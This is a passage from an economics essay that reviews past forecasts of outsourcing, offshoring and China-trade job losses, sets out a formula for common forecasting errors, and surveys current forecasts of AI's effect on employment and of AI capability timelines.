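*The Consequences of Domestic Outsourcing on Workers* (Daruich, Kuntze and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using Italian records, in which employers must state why a job ended and can give outsourcing as the reason. A year after being outsourced, workers were 22 percentage points less likely to have a job than similar workers, and after five years they were still almost 8 points less likely. They lost about two-thirds of a year's earnings over the five years, mostly because they were out of work. For food, cleaning, security and logistics workers, applying the German method to the same Italian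 records gave a cumulative loss of 11 percent of a year's earnings, compared with 45 percent using the employers' stated reasons.

Italian law makes it hard to fire people, and some companies seem to have used outsourcing to get around it. Many of the firms receiving the outsourced work were new, and a good number soon shut down. The Italian figures may therefore be a poor guide to the United States, where employers can usually dismiss people directly.

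In Brazil, Felix and Wong found that the employment rate of the guards who lost their jobs returned to normal within five years. But many had changed occupation, and their wages stayed about 12 percent lower. Over a lifetime they lost the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.5 years of their old earnings.

French contractors cut hours more than hourly pay. Godechot and Lojkine identified 764 group transfers to cleaning, catering and security firms, covering 4,558 workers. Yearly earnings fell about 10 percent and had not recovered seven years later, but hourly wages fell only 1 or 2 percent. The workers lost 1 to 1.5 hours a week and 3 to 10 days a year. In interviews, managers and union representatives said that contractors bid against each other for a site and often win by promising to clean it in fewer hours. One cleaner, who worked 22 hours a week for two companies, said a raise of about 10 percent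 made little difference to her compared with an extra seven-hour shift on a Sunday.

Outsourcing inside a country does not necessarily eliminate many jobs overall. A bank that dismisses its janitors still needs its offices cleaned, and that work, unlike a call center's, cannot be moved abroad. In Germany the number of people in cleaning, security and logistics occupations stayed about the same over three decades, while the share of all workers employed by temp agencies or by contractors in those three fields rose from 2 percent to almost 8. Contractors hired roughly as many people as other employers let go, though not always the same people.

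### The case for efficiency

A contractor can also save money without paying anyone less. A payroll company that serves 500 clients can spread the cost of its software and tax specialists over all of them, and a security company can send a replacement when a guard is sick. RAND expected such benefits because each specialized firm would do what it did best.

The evidence for such gains is strongest in skilled work. Daruich and colleagues found that software developers and consultants earned somewhat more after their employers outsourced them, while cooks earned much less. A Turkish study that Godechot and Lojkine review also found higher pay for skilled workers and lower pay for the rest. A specialist firm may give a developer better projects and colleagues than a bank's back office would.

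There are more signs of cost-shifting in low-paid services. German employers that paid above-market wages were more likely to outsource. Italian companies tended to outsource a few years after their sales had dropped, which looks more like an attempt to cut costs than a search for better suppliers. French interviewees described workers rushing and buildings getting dirtier, so some of the saving came from buying less cleaning. Labor costs are not the only consideration, though. The Upjohn Institute describes Michigan schools and hospitals that wanted to save money but kept some food and cleaning staff under their own control, partly out of concern for the safety of children and patients.

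A client's lower bill is evidence of efficiency only if the client saves more than the workers lose, or gets better work for the same money. Testing this would require data on the amount and quality of cleaning as well as pay, but the wage studies cover only pay.

### Where the forecasters looked

Forrester and Gartner estimated how many jobs might go abroad. The BLS projections by industry could show janitors moving from banks to cleaning companies, but not any change in pay.

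RAND came closest. It wrote that workers would need benefits they could carry from job to job, but it tied this to higher turnover and to nonstandard work such as freelancing. Neither describes a janitor whose job continues under a new employer. RAND also cited studies that put displaced workers' permanent earnings losses at 5 to 15 percent, but it did so in discussing foreign trade. Researchers later measured losses of about that size among outsourced cleaners and guards.

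A forecaster in 2004 had enough information to consider domestic pay as well. As Dube and Kaplan note, the economist Katharine Abraham had shown in 1990 that contractors' workers tended to earn less and have fewer benefits. If the share of guards employed by contractors rose from 50 to 60 percent, and contractors paid 15 percent less, the average guard's pay would fall by about 1.5 percent, with no change in the number of guards.

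## Errors the forecasts share

Forecasters who counted jobs could not have predicted a cut in janitors' pay, but they also got many of the job counts wrong. Seven errors recur in the forecasts of free agents, temps and offshored work, and most of these errors exaggerated the change. Some economists expected too little change, and their most serious error was about manufacturing.

### From exposed jobs to employment

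Four numbers connect a claim that jobs will move abroad to a claim about employment. N is the number of jobs at the start. E is the share of them that are exposed, meaning that someone abroad could do the work. A is the share of exposed jobs that employers actually move by a given date. G is how much employment would have grown by then if no work had moved. Growth raises the number of jobs to N(1 + G), and the moves then remove the fraction EA of them, so the net change in employment is

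N[(1 + G)(1 − EA) − 1]

Suppose a group of occupations has 10 million jobs, a quarter of them exposed to offshoring. If demand grows 15 percent, the total would reach 11.5 million, of which 2,875,000 would be exposed. If employers then move a fifth of the exposed jobs abroad, or 575,000, there are 10,925,000 left, which is still 925,000 more than at the start. Employment would fall only if employers moved more than about 52 percent of the exposed jobs.

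### Seven ways to get a wrong number

Treating exposed jobs as lost jobs means setting A at 1. In the example, a reader who made this mistake would count 2.5 million jobs as lost, more than four times the number that moved. ITIF made this mistake with Blinder's estimate of the jobs that employers could move.

Other readers get the number of moved jobs right but mistake it for the change in employment. They expect employment to fall by 575,000 when it rises by 925,000, because they leave out growth of 1.5 million jobs. The Associated Press made this mistake with Forrester's 3.3 million jobs. In *False Alarmism*, a later ITIF report, Atkinson and Wu (2017) argue that people who fear automation make much the same mistake by forgetting the jobs that follow when higher productivity lowers prices and people spend more.

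Comparing a narrow measure of contract work with a later, broader one can make contracting seem to grow when it hasn't. If one survey finds 700,000 contractors among 10 million workers, and a survey with more detailed questions finds 1.5 million ten years later, contracting seems to have more than doubled even if nobody changed jobs. Much of the rise in alternative work that Katz and Krueger first reported came from this kind of comparison.

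Forecasters also tend to take G from the year they are writing. BLS (2015) reviewed three rounds of its own projections and reported that it had assumed unemployment of 5.4 percent for 2006, 4.7 percent for 2008 and 4.0 percent for 2010, each at or near the rate in the projection's starting year. It also raised its projection of yearly productivity growth from 1.2 percent in the 1996 round to 2.8 percent in the 2000 round, after the technology boom. Other government agencies assumed unemployment of 4.5 to 5.2 percent for 2010. The actual rate was 9.6 percent, so a better assumption would have removed only about one point of BLS's 5.6-point miss. The recession explains the rest. BLS has since tied its assumption to an estimate of the unemployment rate the economy can sustain.

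A slump has the opposite effect, making offshoring losses look larger than they are. If G in the example is −5 percent, employment falls by 975,000, although employers moved only 475,000 jobs offshore. Blaming offshoring for the whole decline roughly doubles its apparent effect, and extending the decline into the next decade adds a second error. Computer jobs, for example, shrank after 2001 but later recovered.

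Several forecasters assumed that employers would respond to cheap communication only by sending work abroad. An employer whose work can be done anywhere might instead hire in a cheaper part of the country, let staff work from home, buy software or change nothing. Suppose employers change the arrangements for 60 percent of the exposed jobs but send only a third of those abroad. A is then 0.2, as before. A forecaster who predicted the 60 percent correctly but assumed that all those jobs would leave the country would set A at 0.6 and expect employment to fall by 225,000 instead of rising by 925,000. Blinder identified many jobs that people could do from a distance, and Americans ended up doing many of them from home.

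A forecast of how many jobs will move needs a date, because the same number can be a large or a small change depending on how many years it covers. Moving 575,000 jobs means 115,000 a year over five years but 23,000 a year over 25. Malone and Laubacher expected freelancers to take over much of the work of large firms but named no year. Even a correct forecast can look wrong for a long time if the change is slow to start. Someone who predicted in 1925 that elevator operators would disappear would have been right, but the number of operators rose for the next 25 years. Atkinson and Wu report that Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, that the number of operators kept growing to 114,473 in 1950, and that the occupation had all but disappeared by 1990.

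Finally, forecasters accepted weak early statistics as confirmation. Suppose a survey finds that employers have moved 0.5 percent of exposed jobs, and a second survey two years later finds 1 percent. If the share doubles every two years, it reaches 32 percent ten years later. If it rises by a quarter of a point a year, it reaches 3.5 percent. Both paths fit the two surveys, but employment in the example would grow by 580,000 on the first and by 1.4 million on the second. In 2016 RAND's forecasters took Katz and Krueger's uncorrected figure as confirmation of their own forecast.

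### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats growth and offshoring as separate, but each affects the other. If moving work abroad makes software cheaper and customers buy more of it, G rises. An increase from 15 to 17 percent would add 190,000 jobs in the example. But people who lose their jobs spend less in local shops, which lowers G. The formula also leaves out work that foreign customers send to the United States, and it assumes that exposed jobs would have grown as fast as the others. It counts each moved job as one job lost, even if software would have eliminated the job a year later or the foreign supplier hired two people to do it.

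The forecasts leave out pay. N doesn't change when a contractor takes over a bank's cleaning and pays the same janitor less, or when a programmer loses her job and finds a worse one in the same group of occupations.

The forecasts' other omission is location. Suppose all 575,000 moved jobs come from towns that had a million of the original 10 million. Demand growth would have raised those towns to 1,150,000 jobs, but they lose half of them, so employment there ends up 42.5 percent below where it began. Employment rises 15 percent everywhere else, and the national total still rises by 925,000. For many years economists looked mainly at totals, and by that measure this labor market would look healthy.

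### Forecasts of too little change

In each of the three rounds of projections that BLS reviewed, it had expected manufacturing employment to stay nearly flat. According to BLS's *Manufacturing wage and salary employment, 1996–2016 and projected 2026*, factory jobs instead fell 17 percent from 1996 to 2006, 24 percent from 1998 to 2008, and by a third from 2000 to 2010. BLS called its forecast of nearly flat employment the "largest and most notable error" in its industry projections.

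The mistake resembles extrapolating a boom, except that BLS extrapolated a period of stability. Manufacturing employment had been fairly stable since the mid-1980s, and BLS concluded that its long decline had ended. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, forecast more accurately. It projected a decline in factory jobs for all three periods, though a smaller one than occurred. Continuing the previous decade's trend would also have been slightly more accurate than the BLS forecast.

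Many academic economists were calm about trade for a different reason. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, use furniture workers in North Carolina to explain the reasoning. If workers can change industries and move between regions, a furniture maker who loses his job competes for other work with similar workers everywhere. The losses are spread across so many workers that he ends up little worse off than someone with the same skills in a service job in Houston or Miami. Hanson later told the newsletter Planet Money that economists knew the country created and destroyed millions of jobs a year, and thought it could absorb "a couple of million manufacturing workers".

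The U.S. International Trade Commission studied China's entry into the World Trade Organization in *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999). It used a model of the world economy to make a narrow comparison between actual trade and what trade would have been if China had already cut its tariffs. The United States was already a member and would have to change almost nothing except its textile and clothing quotas, so most of the modeled effects came from changes in China. The commission could not quantify most of China's other trade barriers, such as import licenses. Trade between the two countries totaled $84.7 billion in 1998, less than 1 percent of American output. None of this was wrong, but a model that changes only tariffs cannot predict how fast Chinese factories will grow.

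The commission had estimated that the agreement would raise American exports to China by 10.1 percent and imports from China by 6.4 percent. *China and the States*, published in May 2000 by the Economic Policy Institute, a critic of the deal, used these percentages to forecast jobs. It applied them as growth rates for every year until 2010, although the commission's model described a single shift from one level of trade to another. It forecast that imports would eliminate 1,148,313 jobs and exports would create 276,221, a net loss of 872,091 from trade with China, not counting job growth from other causes. The method was questionable and the job figures were falsely precise, but the forecast underestimated imports. It assumed that they would roughly double after inflation. In current dollars they more than quadrupled, from $81.8 billion in 1999 to about $365 billion in 2010.

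### What trade with China did

In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson began publishing studies of what they called the China shock. They compared local labor markets instead of asking how trade had affected all workers without a degree. Each area's exposure is a weighted sum, Σ sⱼ × ΔIPⱼ, where sⱼ is industry j's share of local jobs and ΔIPⱼ is the national rise in Chinese imports as a share of the market for that industry's goods. If China's share of the furniture market rises by 30 points, a town with 20 percent of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 6 points, and a town with 1 percent has an exposure of 0.3 points.

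American imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture, which would help local factories and hide the damage. The researchers therefore isolated the part of the rise that matched the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. That part probably came from changes in China rather than American demand.

According to the 2021 study, Chinese competition had lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points by 2019, which was 55 percent of the actual decline. For every 100 factory jobs lost to this competition, an exposed area had about 86 fewer people at work, relative to its population. These effects lasted almost a decade after the growth of Chinese imports leveled off around 2010. They were worst in places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries. Only foreign-born workers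 and native-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers.

Hanson (2026), in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs*, lists three things economists had misunderstood: manufacturing was heavily concentrated in particular towns, losing a factory job did lasting damage to a person's earnings, and few people moved away. These problems reinforce one another because a town that loses its main employer also loses spending, house values and tax revenue, and with them the service jobs that might have replaced the factory jobs.

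Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used Census Bureau and tax records to follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the areas exposed to Chinese import competition more than made up for their lost jobs, mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants, schools and clinics. Many of the new jobs went to women, graduates, immigrants and young people starting their first job. The former factory workers on average did not recover, and they were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area. A forecaster who tracked only the number of local jobs would have concluded by 2019 that the problem was over, though many of the people who had lost their jobs were still worse off.

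Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) dispute how much employment areas exposed to Chinese competition lost. In *The China Shock Revisited*, they used confidential records of individual workplaces from 1997 to 2007 and found that gains in service jobs offset the factory losses on average. About 40 percent of the factory jobs lost to this competition came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main business, for example from making goods to designing or distributing them. Employers again had more than one possible response. But this switching happened almost only in areas with many graduates. In less educated areas that depended on manufacturing, service gains barely covered the losses.

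Bloom and his co-authors trace the different result to three choices: which system of industry codes to use, how to scale imports, and whether to start in 1997 or 2000. They write that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about the average area. Both find that factory job losses were large and that areas with few graduates did worst.

Other critics object to national totals that people derive from the local results. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the studies show how some places did relative to others, not what trade with China did to the country. Suppose imports cut factory jobs by 10 percent in one town and by 4 percent in another. The difference is 6 points, and anyone who assumes the second town lost nothing will understate the damage. If the second town gained jobs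 because its businesses could buy cheaper parts, the same assumption would overstate the damage. Autor and his co-authors acknowledge this limit in both the 2021 and the 2025 study. Archbridge Institute's *The Real Story of the China Shock* complains that politicians still cite 2.4 million lost jobs as a national fact.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Policy Institute | 1999–2010 | Forecast for all industries, after export gains | 872,000 lost |
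| Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 work, as Planet Money reported it | 1990–2007 | Manufacturing | About 1.5 million lost |
| Later work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, as Archbridge Institute cites it | 1999–2011 | National total inferred from local comparisons | Up to 2.4 million lost |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1997–2007 | All industries, average local area | Factory losses offset by service gains |
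| BLS | 2000–2010 | Manufacturing, all causes | 5.8 million lost |

Even the larger estimates of job losses are small next to normal turnover. National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024) compares 200,000 lost jobs a year with the 350,000 people who leave a manufacturing job in a typical month. That makes the loss about 5 percent of yearly departures. The comparison is correct, as it was when Bernanke made it for offshoring, but the same reasoning led economists to expect little harm. A working plant usually replaces someone who quits, but a closed plant hires nobody, and its former workers all look for jobs in the same town at once.

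National statistics on occupations did not show the shock either. Atkinson and Wu compared how much the mix of American occupations changed from decade to decade, and found that it changed more slowly from 2000 to 2015 than at any time since 1850. They concluded that forecasts of mass disruption were overstated, "as they always have been." But factory towns lost jobs to China in those same years. A national count of machinists stays the same when a machinist moves to a job in another town, or when a machinist in Texas replaces one in Ohio.

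Cheaper goods compensated most Americans, and most models find a small gain for the country as a whole. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary by a Stanford research center, reports that 6.3 percent of the population lost real income on balance. The surge of Chinese exports affected other countries differently. Autor and his co-authors cite studies that found large factory losses in Britain, smaller ones in Germany and Switzerland, which sold more to China, and job gains in parts of Japan whose manufacturers bought Chinese components. A forecast based only on Chinese exports would have been wrong for several of these countries.

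### How much these cases can prove

The sixteen forecasts in the table at the start are not independent tests. Forrester and BLS appear more than once, and most of the forecasters wrote during the same boom or the bust that followed. The recession of 2007–09 fell within many of their forecast periods. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, the forecasts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nobody has estimated r for this group, but if it were 0.5, the sixteen forecasts would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

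A single outcome is also weak evidence about the method behind a forecast. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, point out that the error may reflect events peculiar to the target year, such as a recession. A small error may be luck. In 1989 BLS projected a labor force of 141.1 million for 2000, close to the actual 140.9 million, but only because two errors offset each other. The Census Bureau had projected too few people, and BLS had expected too large a share of them to work. With the correct population, BLS's participation rates would have given 144.7 million. Its 1991 and 1993 projections missed by more, although they covered shorter periods.

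People are also more likely to remember dramatic forecasts. Suppose consultants' estimates of how many jobs will move range from 1 million to 4 million, and the true figure turns out to be 2 million. If newspapers repeat only the 4 million, a later reader will conclude that consultants exaggerate, even if the average estimate was close. Forrester's estimate of 3.3 million became famous, while few people quoted the McKinsey Global Institute's forecast that about 1 percent of rich countries' service work would move. The seven errors may therefore be more common among famous forecasts than among forecasts in general.

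Picking out the misses can also make careful forecasters look foolish. The journalist David Wessel (2015) recalls in *A century of the Monthly Labor Review* that BLS once projected a 9.2 percent fall in the number of crossing guards, which instead rose 14.5 percent. With hundreds of occupations to project, BLS was bound to get some badly wrong. Wessel admits that he also wrongly predicted that the pay gap between graduates and other workers would stop widening.

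Research on experts suggests that fame is a poor guide to accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts over about two decades, asking for probabilities of specific outcomes so that he could score them. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts did worse than simple statistical rules and that those most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their colleagues. He later wrote that their accuracy approached chance about five years ahead. Most of his questions were about politics. Employment changes less from year to year and follows steadier trends, but many of the forecasts of free agents and offshoring looked 10 to 20 years ahead, and few gave any probability.

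Hindsight also makes errors look more obvious. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups different endings. People tended to think the ending they were given had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A reader who knows that 3.3 million jobs did not visibly disappear, or that factory employment fell by a third, will judge the forecasters in the same way.

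One way to judge these forecasts fairly is to ask what each forecaster could have checked on the day of publication. Pink could have caught his double counting, and BLS could have seen that temp jobs were already falling. But no forecaster in 2007 could reasonably have predicted the pandemic, which made remote work common.

Trade with China falls between these cases. Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, defends the modest estimates of the 1990s, including his own, as probably right for the trade of that time. Imports of manufactured goods from developing countries were then about 2 percent of rich countries' output. Developing countries' exports later tripled as a share of the world economy, and he writes that economists had "no way to know" this would happen. He regrets that they studied broad classes of workers instead of particular industries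 and towns. That mistake was avoidable, because research from the 1980s and 1990s, cited by Autor and his co-authors, showed that imports had already cost workers jobs in exposed industries and regions, that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn less permanently, and that less educated workers rarely moved away after a downturn.

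## How today's forecasts of AI and jobs are made

Forecasters of AI's effect on jobs work in four main ways. Some researchers score occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and others survey experts. Company leaders announce what they expect, and a few groups estimate when AI will outperform people at nearly all office work. In the formula for net employment change, the occupation scores estimate only E, the exposed share of jobs. Few forecasts separately estimate A, the share of those jobs that employers will eliminate, or G, job growth without AI.

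### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, critically examined the estimate step by step.

Frey and Osborne started with 70 of the 702 occupations they found in O*NET, the database Blinder had used for his scores. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine learning experts decided whether a computer with enough data could do all the tasks of each of the 70. They marked 37 as automatable, including accountants, cashiers and taxi drivers, and 33 as not, including surgeons, waiters and preschool teachers. They then picked nine O*NET ratings, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, to stand for abilities that machines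 lacked. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from these ratings and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation. Finally, they added up the 2010 jobs in all occupations with a probability of at least 0.7.

The result depends heavily on that cutoff. Coelli and Borland repeated the last step and got 48 percent with a cutoff of 0.7, 64 percent with 0.5 and 31 percent with 0.9. Melanie Arntz and two co-authors used workers' own descriptions of their tasks and estimated only 9 percent. Coelli and Borland attribute most of the difference to the Arntz team's data, which group all workers into 39 broad occupations.

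Coelli and Borland also criticized the labels. They doubted that a machine could do all of an accountant's job, which includes interviewing staff and advising managers as well as checking books. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they can do much of the interpreting that seemed out of reach in 2019. A more lasting problem is that Frey and Osborne expected jobs that need dexterity to be hard to automate, but their model gave such jobs higher probabilities of automation. The experts had labeled fast-food cooks and sewing machine operators automatable, and the model learned from those labels.

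Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation with job growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Occupations with a probability near zero grew by about 13 percent, and those with a probability near one by about 6 percent. Most of this relation disappeared once they separated routine from nonroutine work, as labor economists had done since 2003. Routine office and sales jobs grew about 1 percent, while the other broad groups grew 11 or 12 percent. The "high risk" occupations grew about 7 percent as a group. One of them, personal care aides, nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

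Five years is a short time over which to test a claim about one or two decades, although the results for 2010 to 2018 were similar. Frey and Osborne also wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". A fair test of their work is therefore whether their ranking helps predict which occupations will do worse, and Coelli and Borland found that it added little.

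In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that widely cited works had described as vulnerable to automation, such as truck drivers, cashiers and translators. Together they grew 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs. The number of translators and interpreters rose by 49 percent. The steepest losses were among telemarketers, who fell by 51 percent, and computer programmers, who fell by 41 percent. The bureau had projected declines of only 11 and 3 percent.

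Handel also looked at how often occupations shrink at the pace needed for a 47 percent loss of jobs over 20 years. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade held only 9 percent of jobs. However, he reads the 47 percent as a forecast of decline, which Frey and Osborne had said it was not. His data end four years before ChatGPT appeared, so they count against the predictions of the 2010s but offer little evidence about language models.

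### From occupations to tasks

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors rated individual tasks instead of whole jobs. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a worker needed to finish it. It scored 0.5 if saving that much time would take additional software built on the model, and 0 if neither would be enough.

The score measures how much AI could speed up work, not whether it will replace workers. If a worker spends half her time on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, she saves a quarter of her time. A firm with 100 such workers could then do the same work with 75 people, or a third more work with all 100. The score can't show which the firm will choose.

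In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, in a report for Anthropic, added data on what people do with Claude, the company's AI model. They call the result "observed exposure". A task counts only if it is feasible by Eloundou's ratings and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets a full score if Claude does the work on its own and half if Claude helps a person do it. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores in each occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

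Suppose a bank's call handler spends 40 percent of her time drafting replies, 30 percent looking up accounts, 20 percent approving refunds and 10 percent training colleagues in person. A model alone could speed up the drafting and the refunds. It would need extra software to speed up the account lookups, so they count half, and it couldn't speed up the training. Her score on Eloundou's scale is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.2, or 75 percent. If people in such jobs draft replies with Claude's help, let it look up accounts on its own and never use it for refunds, her observed exposure is 0.2 + 0.3, or 50 percent, because tasks done with Claude's help count half.

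In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could feasibly do 94 percent of the work by Eloundou's ratings, but actual use covered 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data-entry keyers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no coverage. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check can keep people from using AI for a task it could do. For example, Eloundou's raters gave the top score to authorizing drug refills at a pharmacy, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude doing it.

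Both numbers are already somewhat out of date. The ratings describe the language models of early 2023, and later models can do more. The coverage figure leaves out everyone who uses a competitor's product. Massenkoff and McCrory, who cite Blinder's index as a reason for humility, checked their scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected job growth was 0.6 of a point lower for each additional 10 points of observed exposure, while Eloundou's scores alone showed no relation to it. This slight agreement between two forecasts doesn't show that either is accurate.

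### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked experts for numerical forecasts for specific dates. The team came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, and included Philip Tetlock, who had documented how badly experts forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours.

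The researchers described three versions of AI in 2030 and asked how likely each was:

- In the slow version, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Economists gave this 39 percent.
- In the moderate version, it handles almost all jobs of that kind that take five days. They gave this 47 percent.
- In the rapid version, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. They gave this 14 percent.

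Respondents then forecast economic growth and the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They did this once for the future they expected and again for each scenario, so readers can separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. The participation rate was 62.6 percent in early 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 61.0 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050, or to about 59 percent and 55 percent in the rapid scenario.

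An aging population lowers labor force participation whatever AI does, so Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario as a counterfactual. In that scenario, economists expected a participation rate of 59.2 percent in 2050. The difference from 55 percent is 4.2 points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the researchers round to 10 million. Spread over 24 years, 10 million is about 400,000 people a year. The estimate includes only people who leave the labor force, not those who lose a job and find another.

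The economists expected strong AI but modest economic effects by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists their reasons, including the decades it took for electricity and personal computers to raise productivity and the time needed to build power plants and data centers. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030. They were much less sure about 2050. Their typical range for labor force participation that year in the rapid scenario, meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure, ran from 45.5 to 61 percent.

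The respondents may not be typical. The team invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for opinions that make someone more willing to spend a day on a survey about AI.

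Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a separate poll from May 2026, in which almost two-thirds of a panel of leading American economists were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. A quarter disagreed that it would, and fewer than 10 percent agreed. More than half expected AI to reduce the earning power of many highly skilled workers, a harm that a forecast of job counts would miss.

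### Amodei's one to five years

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview published on May 28, 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and expected unemployment to "spike" to 10–20 percent "in the next one to five years". These quoted words are the reporters' paraphrase. The closest he came to a figure in a direct quotation was "20% of people don't have jobs", which described one possible future that also included a cure for cancer.

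The five years end on May 28, 2030. The unemployment forecast is easy to check because the government publishes the rate every month. The forecast for entry-level jobs is harder to check because no official series counts them and Amodei did not say which occupations he meant. The word "could" also leaves the probability unspecified. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the forecast in January 2026, again giving a range of one to five years, which would move the deadline to January 2031.

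According to the Anthropic report, total unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent if every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job and found no other. For unemployment to reach 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, about two-thirds of that group would have to lose their jobs and stay out of work. American unemployment has risen that fast before, from 5 to 10 percent during the recession of 2007–09, but all kinds of workers lost jobs then.

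Amodei published no model behind the number, and he leads a company that sells the technology. He told Axios that AI companies had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and he proposed a tax on AI use that would cost his own firm money. His message has also varied. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei said in May 2026 that automation could multiply what workers produce. A month later, Amodei suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

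In July 2026 McCrory, who heads economics at the same company, wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". The two forecasts are compatible, because Amodei's deadline is almost three years after McCrory's.

### When AI could do all office work

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's abilities rather than jobs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

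Their forecasts extend trends in how well AI does technical work. The original model used time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organization METR of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. If the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every five and a half months, it reaches about 330 hours in two years. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,000. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the doubling time by roughly that much. Together with other revisions, this moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

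Nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a software engineer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at leading AI companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, it reaches 8 in two years, and engineers work nine times as fast.

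The November revision came mostly from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The group converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They draw on much of the same data, some of it from Anthropic and its employees, so they are not independent confirmations.

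The group includes dates and probabilities in its forecasts and grades them itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November 2026 they judged AI's acceleration of research to be five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that changes this much with each new report needs a wide range around its date. Even a correct date would show only when employers could automate office work, not how many jobs they would cut.

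The table lists the forecasts with a date and the latest figure for comparison.

| Forecast | Date for checking | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20 percent | By May 2030 | 4.0 percent, November 2026 |
| McCrory: no noticeable rise in unemployment due to AI | July 2027 | 4.0 percent, November 2026 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues: participation of 61.0 percent | Early 2030 | 62 percent, February 2026 |
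| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid: about 59 percent | Early 2030 | 62 percent, February 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher likely | End of 2027 | Not reached |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65 percent chance of AI able to do all white-collar work | End of 2027 | Not reached |

### The labor market by December 2026

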